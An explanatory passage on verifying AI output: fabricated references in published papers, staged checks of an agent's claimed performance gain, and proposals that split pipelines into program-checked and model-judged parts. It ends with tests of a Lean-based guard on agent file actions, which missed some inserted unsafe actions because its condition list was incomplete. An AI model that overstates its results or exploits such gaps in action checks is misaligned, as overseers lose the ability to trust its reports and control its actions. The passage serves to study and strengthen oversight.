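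Even the simplest of these checks is worth doing. R&D World reports on an analysis that found 2,810 papers with at least one fabricated reference, including 79 systematic reviews, which doctors may rely on for treatment guidelines. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, and none of the retractions was for the fake references.

Reviewers can check a claim about performance by looking at logs, repeating the experiment or measuring the result in use. For example, an agent might report that its changes cut the monthly payroll run from 40 minutes to 10.

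| Check | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the computer's own log of the run | The program started and finished 10 minutes later | It may have skipped some employees |
| Run the same program again on the same data | The result was not a one-off | The data may still be in memory from the earlier run, which makes the program faster |
| Have a colleague write a new timing test, restart the computer and use another month's data | The improvement does not depend on the agent's test | The live system may be slower than the test machine |
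| Measure the live system for three months | The payroll took about 10 minutes in those months | Something else, such as a new server, may have caused the improvement |

The checks become more expensive further down the table, and a failure at any stage makes the later ones unnecessary.

Measurements also have errors. If the run time normally varies by five minutes from month to month, a drop from 40 minutes to 10 is clear after one month, but a drop from 40 to 38 is not. Comparing the old and new versions side by side on the same server would remove the last doubt in the table, but it would require keeping both versions running.

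### Dividing a pipeline into checked and judged parts

Several researchers have proposed separating what a program can check from what a model or a person must judge, but they draw the line in different places.

In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will come with checklists showing that several language models have confirmed their accuracy, logic, novelty and readability. He compares this to mathematicians checking AI-written proofs in Lean and programmers running tests. The comparison holds only for some checklist items, such as whether a legal memo's citations exist, which a program can confirm. If three models tick "factual claims are accurate" from memory, they provide only an internal check.

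Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, proposes that researchers publish a "blueprint" with each paper. It would list the paper's claims, evidence and assumptions and record which evidence supports which claim. Reviewers could then examine one link at a time without reconstructing the argument from the text. Ma does not offer this as proof. A generator could still fill in a blueprint with plausible but wrong links, though each wrong link would be easier to find.

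*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a company preprint, uses Lean to check the parts of a pipeline that follow fixed rules. Suppose a medical system recommends a drug and lists ten supporting claims. A language model judges whether the drug's official label supports or contradicts each claim. Lean then confirms that the system has applied its rule correctly, for example by blocking the recommendation if the contradicted claims carry too much weight. Koomullil states that this does not establish that a diagnosis or recommendation is correct.

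| Proposal | What a program checks | What a model or person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham | Formal proofs, tests and similar items | Accuracy, logic, novelty and readability |
| Ma | Which claims have recorded evidence | Whether the evidence supports the claim |
| Koomullil | Whether the stated rules hold for the labels supplied | Whether the labels are right |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a formula matches the known digits or an object has the required properties | Whether a formula uses forbidden methods |

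In a test on questions about Wikipedia articles, Koomullil's procedure caught every contradiction he had planted but also blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% to catch the same contradictions. Natural contradictions may be harder to detect than planted ones, as with other kinds of error.

In a second test, agents worked with files, and Lean checked each proposed action against a list of conditions, such as which files the agent was allowed to delete. This blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had inserted, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands, and it blocked no legitimate deletions. Lean checked the other third correctly, but they satisfied every condition because the list was incomplete. Koomullil could identify the missing conditions from the logs.
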